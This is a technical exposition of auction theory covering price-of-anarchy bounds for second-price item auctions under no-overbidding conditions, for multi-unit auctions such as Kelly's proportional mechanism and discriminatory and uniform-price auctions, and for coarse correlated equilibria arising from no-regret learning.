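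Dütting and Kesselheim proved in 2015 that no winner-pays-bid auction for single-minded bidders has a competitive efficiency better than order 1/√m. Roughgarden and colleagues point out that such limits have nothing to do with how hard it is to compute a good allocation. The communication argument for simple auctions doesn't explain this limit either, because a single-minded bidder can describe her valuation by naming one bundle and one amount. The theorem limits what a proof based on competitive efficiency can guarantee, but it doesn't show that every such auction has an equilibrium this bad.

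## Second-price item auctions and the no-overbidding condition

In a second-price auction for one item, bidding your true value is never worse than any other bid. This no longer holds when several such auctions run at the same time, because a bidder who cares about bundles has no single true value for an item. Some equilibria of these simultaneous auctions lose almost all of the optimal welfare, because bidders don't pay their own bids and can deter rivals by bidding enormous amounts. If equilibrium bids satisfy a condition called no-overbidding, the price of anarchy is 2.

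### Why truthful bidding no longer works

In an example by Feldman and colleagues, Alice needs only one of two items, and either is worth 1 to her. Bob's valuation is additive, so he can safely bid his true values, which are 0.9 for one item and 1.1 for the other. Alice doesn't know which is which. Her best response is to bid between 0.9 and 1 on both items. She then wins exactly one, pays 0.9 and gains 0.1. If she bid on only one item, she would win it half the time and gain 0.05 on average.

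But if Bob bid 0.4 on each item, the same bids would win Alice both items for 0.8, a gain of 0.2, while bidding on only one item would gain her 0.6. She therefore has no bids that are best whatever Bob does. More generally, Syrgkanis and Tardos point out that a combination of truthful auctions need not be truthful.

### Winning for free

The worst equilibria can occur with only one item. Suppose Bob values it at 10 and Alice values it at 1. Alice bids 11 and Bob bids 0. Alice wins and pays nothing, so she can't do better. Bob would have to pay 11 to win, so he can't gain either. Welfare is 1 instead of 10, and the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare grows without bound if we raise Bob's value and Alice's bid together.

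In a first-price auction, Alice would pay 11 for an item worth 1 to her. Here her bid costs her nothing as long as Bob stays out. To get any bound at all, we have to exclude such equilibria, and there are two common ways to define the condition:

- *Strict no-overbidding*: for every set S of items, a bidder's bids on S add up to at most v_i(S).
- *Expected no-overbidding*: the bids with which a bidder wins add up, on average, to at most the average value of what she wins.

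A bidder who follows the strict version cannot lose money, whatever her rivals do. The expected version protects her only on average and only if her rivals behave as expected, but she would then at least break even on average even if the seller switched to first-price rules after seeing the bids. The expected version also allows some bids that the strict version forbids. In the first example, Alice may bid 0.95 on both items because she wins only one of them, even though her bids add up to 1.9 and the pair is worth 1.

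First-price and all-pay auctions don't need a separate no-overbidding condition. Bidders in these auctions pay their winning bids and could always stay out, so every equilibrium satisfies no-overbidding in expectation.

### Is the condition reasonable?

The no-overbidding condition is reasonable for a single item, because bidding above one's value never does better than bidding truthfully and can do much worse. For example, if Alice values the item at 1 and bids 11 while Bob bids 10, she wins, pays 10 and loses 9.

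With several items, this argument is weaker, because a bidder can overbid without using a dominated strategy. Feldman and colleagues give an example with n bidders and n items. Take n = 100, and suppose each bidder needs only one item. Each of 99 bidders values an item of her own at 0.99 and a single item that all 99 want at the same amount. The last bidder values any of the 99 individual items at 1. She bids 1 on each of them, and the others bid 0 on their own items and 0.99 on the shared one.

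Carol wins 99 items for free but can use only one. Another bidder would have to pay 1 for an item she values at 0.99, so nobody gains by deviating. Welfare is 1.99, and the optimum is about 99. Yet no other strategy is always at least as good as Carol's. If 98 of the items were too expensive and the remaining one cost 0.995, she would need a bid above 0.995 on that item, and she can't know in advance which one it will be.

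So assuming that bidders avoid dominated strategies isn't enough to guarantee the no-overbidding condition. Feldman and Shabtai (2020), in *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding*, also cite laboratory evidence against it, in which people overbid in second-price auctions and keep doing so with experience. The condition is best read as a description of the equilibria that a bound covers, not as a prediction of how bidders will behave.

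### Why half of the welfare is safe

*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (September 2026) gives the most general proof. It shows that every mixed or coarse correlated equilibrium with expected no-overbidding achieves at least half of the optimal welfare for all valuations, including those with complements.

Let O_i be bidder i's share of the optimal allocation, let s be the number of items in it, and let p_j be the highest rival bid on item j. The bidder deviates as in the proof of the 4m bound for complements, but bids higher, offering (s/ε)·E[p_j] on each item j in O_i for a small ε > 0. By the same argument, she wins all of O_i with probability at least 1 − ε. Her expected payment is at most the sum of E[p_j] over O_i, however high she bids, because she pays only the rival bids on the items she wins.

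For example, if the average rival bids on two items are 3 and 1 and ε is 1%, she bids 600 and 200. She wins both items at least 99% of the time and pays at most 4 on average. Under the all-pay rule she would pay 800, so such bids give only a weak bound in pay-your-bid auctions with complements.

Since ε can be as small as we like, her equilibrium utility must be at least

v_i(O_i) − Σ_{j∈O_i} E[p_j].

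The rival bid p_j is at most the winning bid on item j. Adding up over all bidders gives

Σ_i E[u_i] ≥ OPT − E[sum of the winning bids].

Second-price revenue can be zero even when the bids are high, so the proof cannot subtract revenue here as a smoothness proof would. By expected no-overbidding, the expected sum of the winning bids is at most E[SW]. The expected sum of the utilities is also at most E[SW], because payments are never negative. Hence E[SW] ≥ OPT − E[SW], and the price of anarchy is at most 2.

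If winning bids exceed the value of what bidders win by up to 20% on average, the calculation in the last step still gives a bound of 2.2. Moderate overbidding of the kind seen in experiments would therefore weaken the guarantee but not eliminate it.

### Two bidders who each get the wrong item

The bound is tight even for two bidders and two items. In an example that Feldman and Shabtai take from Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira, Alice and Bob each need only one item.

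| | Alice's value | Alice's bid | Bob's value | Bob's bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second item | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Alice wins the second item for free and gains 1. She prefers the first item, but she would have to pay 1 for it and would again gain 1. Bob is in the same position, so the bids are a pure equilibrium, and they satisfy even the strict condition. Welfare is 2, and swapping the items would raise it to 4.

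The two winning bids add up to 2 and are high enough to keep each bidder from taking the better item. Nobody pays these bids and the seller receives nothing, so they don't count towards welfare as revenue.

Feldman and Shabtai object that Alice's bid of 0 on the first item is strangely low. The first item would add 1 to her value even if she wins the second, so bidding 1 on it could never hurt her. If both bidders raised their low bids to 1, each would pay 1 for the item they now get for free, and the bids would no longer be in equilibrium.

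They therefore study a *no-underbidding* condition, which requires each bidder to bid, on every item she loses, at least the value it would add to the items she wins. Let X_i be the items bidder i wins. If valuations are submodular, the items of O_i that she loses would together add at most the sum of what each would add to X_i alone, so her bids on them total at least v_i(O_i) − v_i(X_i). The price of each of these items is at least her bid, so summing over bidders gives revenue of at least OPT − SW.

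For submodular bidders, this inequality implies a bound of 2 under no-underbidding alone, even if bidders overbid, because revenue cannot exceed welfare in equilibrium. If no-overbidding also holds, total utility and revenue are each at least OPT − SW. Their sum is SW, so SW ≥ 2 · OPT − 2 · SW, and the bound falls to 3/2.

The 3/2 bound is better than the 1.58 of first-price item bidding. However, it depends on bidders raising their bids on items they lose, even though they gain nothing by doing so. It also depends on submodularity. With XOS bidders, no-underbidding on single items allows a price of anarchy of order m if bidders may overbid, and adding it to no-overbidding doesn't improve the bound of 2. Feldman and Shabtai recover 3/2 for XOS bidders with a stronger condition on sets of items.

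### Whether deviations may overbid

Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved the first bound of 2, for XOS bidders. According to Feldman and colleagues, Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011) extended it to subadditive bidders under the strict condition, and Fu, Kleinberg and Lavi (2012) extended it to all valuations. Both extensions apply only to pure equilibria, which may not exist.

For mixed equilibria with subadditive bidders, Feldman and colleagues proved a bound of 4, which also holds when values are private and independent. In their proof, a bidder copies her rivals' bids, as in the first-price proof, but before bidding she drops a set of items whose copied bids add up to at least the set's value. The remaining bids satisfy the strict no-overbidding condition. They still secure her half the value of her optimal share, minus the rival bids, which leads to ½ · OPT ≤ 2 · E[SW] and so to the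 bound of 4.

They took this extra step because they apply the condition to deviations as well as to equilibrium bids. The 2026 proof applies it only to equilibrium bids, so a deviating bidder may bid 600 for an item worth 5 to her. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* argues against restricting deviations, since this can create artificial equilibria that survive only because the rules forbid a profitable bid.

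Feldman and colleagues give an example of such an equilibrium, with private values. Two bidders each win three items for free. Each bidder values her own three items at 0.97 in total, but would value the other's three at 2. The rival bids on those items are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.85, in an unknown order. A bidder could win all three by bidding just above 0.85 on each. She would pay 0.97 and gain 1.03, compared with her current 0.97. But her bids would total just over 2.55, more than the 2 the items are worth to her, so the no-overbidding condition forbids them. Swapping the two sets of items would raise total welfare from 1.94 to 4, a ratio of about 2.06.

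### What the bound means for complements

The choice of no-overbidding condition matters far more with complements. The strict condition is useless because it forbids a bidder who values single items at nothing from bidding on any of them. Feldman and colleagues state that losses of order √m carry over from first-price to second-price auctions under the expected condition. This seems to contradict the bound of 2 for all valuations, but the results are compatible if they allow different deviations.

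Suppose Alice values a set of ten items at 10 and any smaller set at 0, while Bob needs only one item and values it at 1.1. Alice bids 0 on everything. Bob picks an item at random, bids 1.1 on it and wins it for free. Alice could win all ten items for a total of 1.1 by bidding just above 1.1 on each. But those bids would add up to more than 11, which exceeds the set's value of 10.

If deviations must satisfy the condition, Alice may not do this. Outbidding Bob on only k of the items doesn't help, because she would win the full set with probability k/10, for an average value of k, while her winning bids would total more than 1.1k. The bids are then an equilibrium with welfare of 1.1 instead of 10. With more items, the ratio can come close to m.

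If deviations may overbid, Alice makes the switch and gains 8.9, so this equilibrium disappears. In fact, no equilibrium of this auction satisfies the expected condition:

- Suppose Bob sometimes wins. Alice can always win everything by bidding very high and paying Bob's bids, so his winning bids must total at least 10 on average when he wins. Since his winnings are worth only 1.1 to him, he overbids.
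- Suppose Alice always wins everything. Her ten bids may total at most 10 on average, so on some item her bid averages at most 1. Bob could bid high on that item and gain at least 0.1 on average.

All of the auction's equilibria involve overbidding. In one, Alice bids 2 on every item and Bob bids 0, and the outcome is efficient. In another, Bob bids 11 on one item and Alice bids 0, and the outcome loses 89% of the optimal welfare. The no-overbidding condition excludes them all, so the bound of 2 holds vacuously for this auction.

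In a first-price or all-pay auction, the no-overbidding condition excludes no equilibria, so the inefficient equilibria that arise with complements still count towards the price of anarchy. The bound of 2 therefore doesn't show that a seller facing complements should prefer second-price auctions. The bound is more informative for XOS bidders, because Feldman and Shabtai show that a pure equilibrium without overbidding always exists for them. Such an equilibrium may not exist for subadditive bidders.

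## Several identical units

A *multi-unit auction* sells m copies of the same good, such as government bonds or carbon permits. A bidder cares only about how many units she gets, so the m numbers v(1), …, v(m) describe her valuation completely. She has *decreasing marginal values* if no unit adds more than the one before it, which for identical items is the same as submodularity. Christodoulou and colleagues designed an all-pay mechanism for such bidders with a price of anarchy of exactly 4/3. The standard auction in which winners pay their bids has a weaker guarantee of 1.58, but its actual price of anarchy may be lower, as it is in the two-bidder case whose exact value we know.

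### Buying a share of the supply

The mechanism has the name Random PSAM, short for random proportional-share allocation mechanism. Each bidder submits a single amount b_i and pays it whatever happens. If all the bids add up to B, she receives

m · b_i / B

units on average. This is rarely a whole number, so the mechanism rounds it up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average right.

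Suppose six units are for sale and the bids are 25, 16 and 19. The average numbers of units are then 2.5, 1.6 and 1.9. Rounding each number separately could hand out seven units, so the mechanism has to round them jointly. Christodoulou and colleagues give the following solution:

| Probability | First bidder | Second bidder | Third bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
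| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One way to get these probabilities is to lay the three numbers end to end as stretches of a line from 0 to 6, draw a random u between 0 and 1, and, for each of the points u, u + 1, …, u + 5, give one unit to the bidder whose stretch contains it. A stretch of length 2.5 always contains two or three of these points. The same procedure works for any bids.

The mechanism uses only the two nearest whole numbers, which matters because other lotteries with the same average number of units can be worth less to the bidder. For example, a bidder who values one unit at 10 and two units at 16, and whose bid buys 1.4 units on average, gets one unit 60% of the time and two units 40% of the time, which is worth 12.4 to her. If she instead got both units 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, she would still get 1.4 units on average, but this would be worth only 11.2.

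Her expected value therefore lies on the straight line between v(1) and v(2), and in general on the curve that joins the points v(0), v(1), v(2) and so on with straight lines. This makes the auction equivalent to a mechanism Frank Kelly proposed in 1997, which divides a resource such as bandwidth among users in proportion to their bids and charges each user her bid. If the users' valuations are these curves, the same bids give the same expected utilities in both games. The optimal welfare is also the same. Dividing units into fractions can't give higher welfare than the best allocation of whole units, because one could randomly round the fractions without changing the expected value.

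### Why nobody randomises

In an ordinary all-pay auction, no fixed bids are stable because a tiny increase in a bid can turn a loss into a win. Under the proportional rule, a slightly higher bid wins only slightly more of the supply. If a bidder's rivals bid R in total, a bid of y gets her the fraction y/(y + R). This fraction rises ever more slowly as y grows, and with decreasing marginal values, her value rises ever more slowly as the fraction grows, so her expected utility has a single peak.

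This remains true if the rivals randomise, because an average of such curves has the same shape. Caragiannis and Voudouris use this in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* to prove that every mixed equilibrium of Kelly's mechanism is pure, because if two different bids were both optimal for a bidder, a bid between them would be better than either.

To find the equilibrium, let x_i be bidder i's fraction of the supply, and let p_i be her marginal value for a unit multiplied by m, so that p_i is what the whole supply would be worth at that rate. If she raises her bid by a small amount d, her fraction grows by (1 − x_i) · d/B. This is worth p_i times as much and costs her d, so at an optimal bid

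p_i · (1 − x_i) = B.

A bidder whose p_i is below B even for her first unit bids nothing. Both factors on the left fall or stay constant as x_i grows, so a larger B means smaller fractions for everybody. Since the fractions must add up to 1, only one set is possible.

Christodoulou and colleagues state that the equilibrium is unique. This is true of the allocation, but the bids can vary because the curves have kinks at whole numbers of units. Suppose two units are for sale, and two bidders each value the first unit at 10 and the second at 1. If both bid the same amount, each gets one unit for certain. Any common bid from 0.50 to 5 is an equilibrium, because a bidder who bid less would risk losing a unit worth 10, and one who bid more would gain a chance of a unit worth only 1. Welfare is 20 in all these equilibria, so the choice of bid affects only how much the seller collects.

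### Where the 4/3 comes from

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that Kelly's mechanism never loses more than a quarter of the optimal welfare. Their proof, as Caragiannis and Voudouris describe it, first replaces each bidder's curve with a straight line of slope p_i. The bids remain in equilibrium because the condition above depends only on the slope at x_i.

This change can only make the ratio worse. The original curve is concave, so it lies on or below the line c_i + p_i · x, which touches it at x_i and has c_i ≥ 0. Dropping the constants c_i subtracts the same amount from equilibrium welfare and from an upper bound on the optimum, which raises their ratio.

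With straight lines, the optimum gives everything to the bidder with the largest slope. Call her bidder 1 and choose the units of money so that her slope is 1. Then:

1. Her own condition gives x_1 = 1 − B, so her rivals together get the fraction B.
2. Each active rival has p_i = B/(1 − x_i), which is at least B.
3. Welfare is therefore at least (1 − B) · 1 + B · B = 1 − B + B².

The minimum is 3/4, at B = 1/2. The bound is tight because step 2 loses almost nothing when every rival is small. If bidder 1 faces very many rivals with the same slope s, the total of the bids approaches s, and welfare approaches

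1 − s + s².

When s = 1/2, bidder 1 bids 1/4, and her rivals bid a total of 1/4 and receive half of the supply, which they value half as much as she does.

Bidder 1 stops there because an additional cent raises her fraction but also makes each cent she has already bid buy less. With half of the supply, she gets only half as much for an additional cent as very small bidders do, so in equilibrium her marginal value is twice theirs.

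The loss is smaller with fewer rivals. For a given B, welfare is lowest when the rivals have equal slopes, so minimising over s gives the worst case for each number of rivals.

| Number of rivals | Worst slope s | Bidder 1's fraction | Welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 0.828 | 1.207 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.633 | 0.798 | 1.253 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 0.598 | 0.785 | 1.275 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.535 | 0.762 | 1.313 |
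| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |

### With one unit, a lottery

These ratios don't depend on the number of units, so they also apply when m = 1. The mechanism is then a lottery contest, in which each bidder's chance of winning is her share of total spending. Its worst-case ratio is 1.333, higher than the 1.185 of the ordinary all-pay auction.

For two bidders with values 1 and 1/2, the stronger bidder wins the lottery with probability 2/3 and the all-pay auction with probability 3/4. Expected welfare is therefore 0.833 in the lottery and 0.875 in the auction. The expected welfare loss is larger in the lottery for every pair of unequal values. If the weaker bidder's value is s and the stronger bidder's is 1, the loss is s(1 − s)/(1 + s) in the lottery and s(1 − s)/2 in the all-pay auction.

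If marginal values are constant, a seller with several units could also run a separate all-pay auction for each unit and keep the bound of 1.185. The proportional mechanism has the better guarantee only when marginal values may decrease. Its bound is then still 4/3, whereas the best published bound for separate all-pay auctions is 1.82. Bidders in the proportional mechanism also submit only one number each.

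### When winners pay their bids

In the standard formats, each bidder submits a list of *marginal bids*, one for each additional unit, each no higher than the one before. The m highest marginal bids each win a unit. In a *discriminatory auction*, every winner pays the sum of her winning bids. In a *uniform-price auction*, every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit she wins. With one unit, these are the first-price and second-price auctions, respectively.

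Suppose three units are for sale. Alice bids 9, 7 and 2, and Bob bids 8, 5 and 1. Alice wins two units and Bob wins one. Under the discriminatory rule, Alice pays 16 and Bob pays 8. Under the uniform-price rule, each unit costs 5, so Alice pays 10 and Bob pays 5. Treasuries use such auctions to sell bonds, and many sellers simplify them by asking for a price per unit and a maximum quantity only.

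de Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013), in *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions*, show that every pure equilibrium of the discriminatory auction is efficient, whatever the valuations. In such an equilibrium, all winning bids equal the highest losing bid, since otherwise a winner could lower one of hers. Everybody thus faces one fixed price, as in a pure equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions, and the same argument shows that welfare is optimal.

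When bidders have decreasing marginal values, the price of anarchy of mixed equilibria is at most 1.58. The proof is close to the smoothness argument for first-price auctions. It considers what happens if a bidder who gets x units in the optimal allocation bids for x units at a random fraction of her average value v(x)/x. If she wins only some of them, they are still worth at least this average per unit, because earlier units are worth more than later ones. To win x units, she needs to beat only the x lowest winning bids, so the bids that all the bidders have to beat add up to at most the revenue.

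de Keijzer and colleagues also show that the proof techniques known at the time could not go below 1.58. The grid instance that makes 1.58 tight for simultaneous first-price auctions doesn't help with a lower bound, since its items are not interchangeable.

### The units a large bidder wins anyway

Markakis, Sgouritsa and Tsikiridis instead study the equilibria directly in *Towards a Characterization of Worst Case Equilibria in the Discriminatory Price Auction*. In their model, each bidder has a constant value per unit up to a maximum quantity, and submits a price and a quantity. For two bidders, the price of anarchy of mixed equilibria is 1.1095, which is tight as the number of units grows.

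In the worst case, Alice values every unit at 1 and wants them all, while Bob wants 35.7% of them and values each at 0.526. Alice gets 64.3% of the units even if she bids 0. Both draw their bids from the interval between 0 and 0.357:

- Alice bids at most x with probability 0.169/(0.526 − x), which means that she bids 0 about 32% of the time.
- Bob bids at most x with probability 1.80 · x/(1 − x).

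If Alice bids x, she wins an average fraction 0.643/(1 − x) of the units. She earns 1 − x on each, so her total is 0.643 for every bid in the range. Bob is also indifferent between the bids in the range, for a similar reason. He outbids Alice 58% of the time and then takes units that are worth 0.474 more to her than to him. The expected loss is 0.357 · 0.474 · 0.58, or about 9.9% of the optimum.

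A single-item first-price auction has no such loss. The loss arises here because Alice can't bid more for the contested units without also paying more for the 64.3% she would win anyway. She owes that part of her payment whether or not she outbids Bob, as in an all-pay auction.

Markakis and colleagues prove that an inefficient equilibrium must include a bidder who wins something even when she bids less than every other bidder who makes a profit. Mixed equilibria are therefore efficient if every bidder wants just one unit, or if every bidder wants all of them.

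With more than two bidders the loss can be larger, but the worst known ratio is only 1.1204. An upper bound of 4/3 holds if one bidder wants all the units and also values them most. The proof shows that welfare is at least 1 − x + x², where x is the fraction of the supply that her active rivals want. Kelly's mechanism has the same expression, but here the estimate looks loose, because at x = 0.357 it allows a loss of 23%, more than twice the loss in the two-bidder example. Markakis and colleagues believe that the worst instances have one such large bidder. If they are right, the price of anarchy for their class of valuations is at most 4/3, but so far 1.58 is the only bound that covers every case.

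Each bidder's demand relative to the supply seems to matter more than the number of units. In the two-bidder example, adding units doesn't help, because Alice still wants all of them. Hartline, Shah and von Allmen (2026), in *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply*, consider the opposite case, where every bidder wants one unit and knows only her own value. The loss then vanishes as the supply grows, if each bidder's possible values are spread over a common range with no gaps. With many units, the lowest winning bid becomes almost predictable, so bidders have little reason to gamble.

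### When everybody pays the same price

Under the uniform-price rule, even pure equilibria can be inefficient. A bidder who wins several units has a reason to ask for fewer, because her own bid for an additional unit may set the price of the others. Suppose two units are for sale. Alice values the first at 10 and a second at 9, and Bob wants only one, which he values at 8. If Alice bids truthfully, she wins both at a price of 8 each and earns 3. If she bids for only one unit, the highest losing bid, and so the price, is 0, and she earns 10.

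As in a second-price auction, bounds for this format need a no-overbidding condition. De Keijzer and colleagues proved an upper bound of 3.146 for decreasing marginal values, which also covers private values, and gave an example with a ratio close to 2. In the example, m units are for sale. Alice values her first unit at m and gets no value from any others, while Bob values every unit at 1. Alice bids 1 on each unit and Bob bids 0. Alice wins everything for free, and Bob can't gain because he would have to pay 1 for any unit he took from her. Welfare is m instead of the optimal 2m − 1.

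*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* settled the question in September 2026 with a tight bound of 2.188. The bound applies under three conditions:

- Marginal values do not increase.
- Each bidder submits a price per unit and a quantity.
- The equilibrium satisfies the expected no-overbidding condition, which does not restrict deviations.

The upper bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria, and pure equilibria already reach it.

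An example that combines Bob's constant values with Alice's idle bids reaches 2.188. The supply is very large, and all quantities are fractions of it. Alice now values every unit equally and the whole supply at 1, but she bids for only 15.9% of it. Many small bidders win the rest. Each of them bids on a block of units but needs only one, which he values at the sum of his bids on the block. Nobody bids on more units than they win, so the price is 0.

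Given the small bidders' bids, Alice would have to pay 1 − 0.159/y for each unit to win a larger fraction y. Doubling her purchase to 31.8%, for example, would raise the price from 0 to 0.5 and leave her profit at 0.159, so she has no reason to buy more. The small bidders' values add up to 0.549, so welfare is 0.708. If each of them gave up all but one unit, Alice could have nearly the whole supply, and welfare would be 1.549.

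The ratio depends on bidders bidding for units they don't need, which is a dominated strategy. If the small bidders instead value every unit at exactly what they bid for it, then in the worst case Alice holds a fraction 1/e of the supply and welfare is 1 − 1/e of the optimum. This matches Markakis and Telelis's proof that the price of anarchy of pure equilibria without dominated bids is exactly e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

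### Does the all-pay mechanism do better?

When Christodoulou and colleagues introduced Random PSAM in 2015, they wrote that its efficiency "outperforms all the known bounds" for the usual multi-unit auctions, and gave 1.58 as the bound to beat. This was literally correct, but it compared the exact price of anarchy of their mechanism, 4/3, with what was only an upper bound for mixed equilibria of the discriminatory auction.

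The claim is well supported in the comparison with the uniform-price auction, which has an exact price of anarchy of 2.188, or 1.58 if we consider only pure equilibria without dominated bids. Both are above 4/3. In the example where Alice needs one unit and Bob values every unit at 1, the proportional mechanism is fully efficient.

The claim is doubtful when the comparison is with the discriminatory auction. The following table compares the two auctions in three cases with many units. In each case, one bidder wants all the units and values the whole supply at 1.

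| Her competition | Ratio, Random PSAM | Ratio, discriminatory auction |
|---|---|---|
| Many rivals, who want everything at half her value | 1.33 | 1 |
| One rival, who wants 35.7% at 0.526 times her value | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| One rival, who wants half at twice her value | 1 | 1.04 |

The first row is the worst case for the proportional mechanism, but the discriminatory auction loses no welfare there because every bidder wants all the units. The second row is the worst case for the discriminatory auction with two bidders, and the proportional mechanism still does worse. The proportional mechanism does better in the third row, where the rival's bid gets him exactly the half he should get.

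With two bidders, the worst-case ratio is 1.207 for the proportional mechanism and 1.1095 for the discriminatory auction, at least when values per unit are constant up to a maximum quantity. With more bidders, the discriminatory auction's price of anarchy is between 1.1204 and 1.58. To confirm that the all-pay mechanism is better in the worst case, one would need an example of the discriminatory auction with a ratio above 4/3, and the known examples are far below that.

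The comparison also changes if bidders can correlate their bids. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* shows that the bound of 1.58 is then tight for the discriminatory auction. For Kelly's mechanism, Caragiannis and Voudouris prove that coarse correlated equilibria achieve at least half of the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. They could not find a coarse correlated equilibrium that was not pure, so the true value may still be 4/3.

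## Correlated bids and private values

The bounds for mixed equilibria assume that bidders randomise independently and know one another's values. The smoothness bound of 2 for all-pay auctions still holds if bids are correlated or if values are private but independent. The bounds of 1.185 and 1.82 fail when bids are correlated, because some coarse correlated equilibria of a single-item all-pay auction lose half of the optimal welfare.

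### Bidders who learn from past auctions

The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how bidders would find one. In *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, Feldman and colleagues point out that computing a Nash equilibrium is typically hard, which makes it a doubtful prediction of what bidders will do. Roughgarden and colleagues add that it is especially unreasonable to expect bidders to work out an equilibrium in advance when they meet repeatedly and each auction matters little. An online advertiser, for example, is more likely to try different bids and keep the ones that did well.

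Suppose a seller holds an all-pay auction every day for an item that Alice values at 10. After 100 days she has earned an average of 1 a day. If she had always bid 4, she would have won on 60 of those days against her rivals' actual bids and earned an average of 6 − 4 = 2 a day. Her *regret* for not having bid 4 is 1 a day. A bidder learns *without regret* if, for every fixed bid, her average daily regret tends to zero or below as the number of days grows. Several simple algorithms achieve this whatever the rivals do, even if the bidder observes only her own payoffs.

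If everyone learns in this way, all the bids from a randomly chosen past day together form a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no bidder could have gained on average by committing to a fixed bid. The bids can be correlated because all the bidders react to the same history. For example, two bidders who both cut their bids after an expensive week will tend to bid low on the same days.

The smoothness proof carries over unchanged because each bidder's deviation does not depend on anyone's bids. With XOS bidders and any number of items, average welfare is therefore eventually at least half the optimum under the all-pay rule and at least 63% of it under the first-price rule, even if the bids never converge.

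### An all-pay auction that loses half

The all-pay auction that loses half of the optimal welfare comes from *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* and has only one item. (According to the paper's disclosure, ChatGPT produced the first version of the example, which the authors then checked and substantially rewrote.)

There are n ≥ 4 bidders. One strong bidder values the item at 1, and n − 1 weak bidders each value it at

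v = (n − 1)/(2(n − 2)),

which is slightly more than 1/2 when n is large. The bids come from a joint lottery:

- Draw z uniformly from [0, 1], and independently draw two different weak bidders at random, in random order.
- The first of the two bids z and the second bids z/(n − 2).
- Everyone else bids 0, including the strong bidder.

The first weak bidder always wins, so welfare is v and the ratio is 1/v = 2(n − 2)/(n − 1). The ratio is 1.82 with 12 bidders and 1.98 with 102, and it approaches 2 as n grows.

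Every bidder's expected utility is zero. This is obvious for the strong bidder, who never pays and never wins. A weak bidder comes first with probability 1/(n − 1), so her expected value is v/(n − 1) = 1/(2(n − 2)). She bids 1/2 on average when she comes first and 1/(2(n − 2)) when she comes second, and each happens with probability 1/(n − 1). Her expected payment is therefore

(1/(n − 1)) · (1/2 + 1/(2(n − 2))) = 1/(2(n − 2)),

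exactly as much as her expected value.

Could anyone do better by committing to a fixed bid b? The strong bidder would face a highest rival bid of z. She would win with probability b and pay b, so she would again earn zero, and a bid above 1 would lose money. A weak bidder would face z/(n − 2) on the occasions when she would have come first, and z otherwise. If b is at most 1/(n − 2), she wins with probability

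(1/(n − 1)) · (n − 2)b + ((n − 2)/(n − 1)) · b = 2(n − 2)b/(n − 1).

Multiplying by v gives an expected value of b, equal to her payment. If b is between 1/(n − 2) and 1, her chance of winning grows more slowly, and she earns (1/(n − 2) − b)/2, which is at most zero. Bids above 1 cost more than the item is worth to her. Nobody can gain by deviating, so the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

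The small second bid is essential because without it, a weak bidder could commit to bidding one cent and still win whenever she would have come first. With 12 bidders, this would earn her almost 0.55/11 = 0.05 on average.

The weak bidders also often bid more than 0.55, which is what the item is worth to them. If they never did, the strong bidder could bid slightly more than 0.55 and earn nearly 0.45. In this lottery the winning bid can be anything up to 1, so the strong bidder has no profitable bid. A weak bidder who has to bid 0.9 loses 0.35. She accepts this only because, in a coarse correlated equilibrium, she must choose between following the lottery every time and ignoring it altogether. If she could change her bid after seeing it, she would know from a bid of 0.9 that hers was the highest and that the second bid was only 0.09.

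The smoothness bound of 2 is therefore tight for coarse correlated equilibria, and the bounds of 1.185 and 1.82 depend on independent bids. The second inequality in the proof of the 1.82 bound fails here. It would guarantee 2/3 of the optimal welfare, but the actual welfare is barely above 1/2.

### The same question for first-price auctions

Without correlation, a first-price auction for one item is fully efficient, but with correlated bids it can lose 37% of the welfare. Syrgkanis gave an example that attains the smoothness bound of e/(e − 1), and a simple version has only two bidders. Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 0. They always make the same random bid t, which is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e. Ties at 0 go to Bob, and all other ties go to Alice.

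Alice wins 63% of the time, and her payments average 0.264 per auction, so she earns 1/e ≈ 0.368. Every positive bid up to 1 − 1/e would earn her the same amount, so she gains nothing by committing to one. Bob earns nothing and would lose money if he won at a positive price. Welfare is therefore 1 − 1/e instead of 1.

This would no longer be an equilibrium if Alice could change her bid after seeing her instructions. Whenever she was told to bid 0, she would know that Bob was bidding 0 too, and she could win by bidding one cent. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a stricter notion, each bidder learns her own bid from the lottery and cannot gain by changing it. Feldman and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction produces the same winners and payments as a mixture of pure equilibria. Every such equilibrium is therefore efficient and gives the seller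 at least the second-highest value, even if bidders bid above their values.

The choice of learning algorithm can therefore greatly affect efficiency. A bidder with no *swap regret* could not have done better even by replacing one bid with another wherever it occurred, such as bidding 4 every time she bid 3. If all bidders meet this stronger condition, their bids approach the correlated equilibria, and a first-price auction for one item becomes efficient. With ordinary no-regret learning, only 63% of the optimal welfare is guaranteed.

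Overbidding lowers welfare in the worst case here too. In the example, Bob bids up to 0.63 for an item that is worthless to him. If no bidder bids above her value, Feldman and colleagues show that coarse correlated equilibria achieve at least 81.4% of the optimal welfare, a ratio of 1.23, and that this bound is tight. In the worst case, the second bidder values the item at 0.726, and the bidder who values it at 1 wins only 32% of the time. The improvement doesn't carry over to several items, where a ratio of 1.58 is tight for XOS bidders even without overbidding.

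The following table compares the two auctions for one item and known values.

| Equilibria | First-price | All-pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash | 1 | 1.185 |
| Correlated | 1 | Between 1.185 and 2 |
| Coarse correlated, no overbidding | 1.23 | At most 2 |
| Coarse correlated | 1.58 | 2 |

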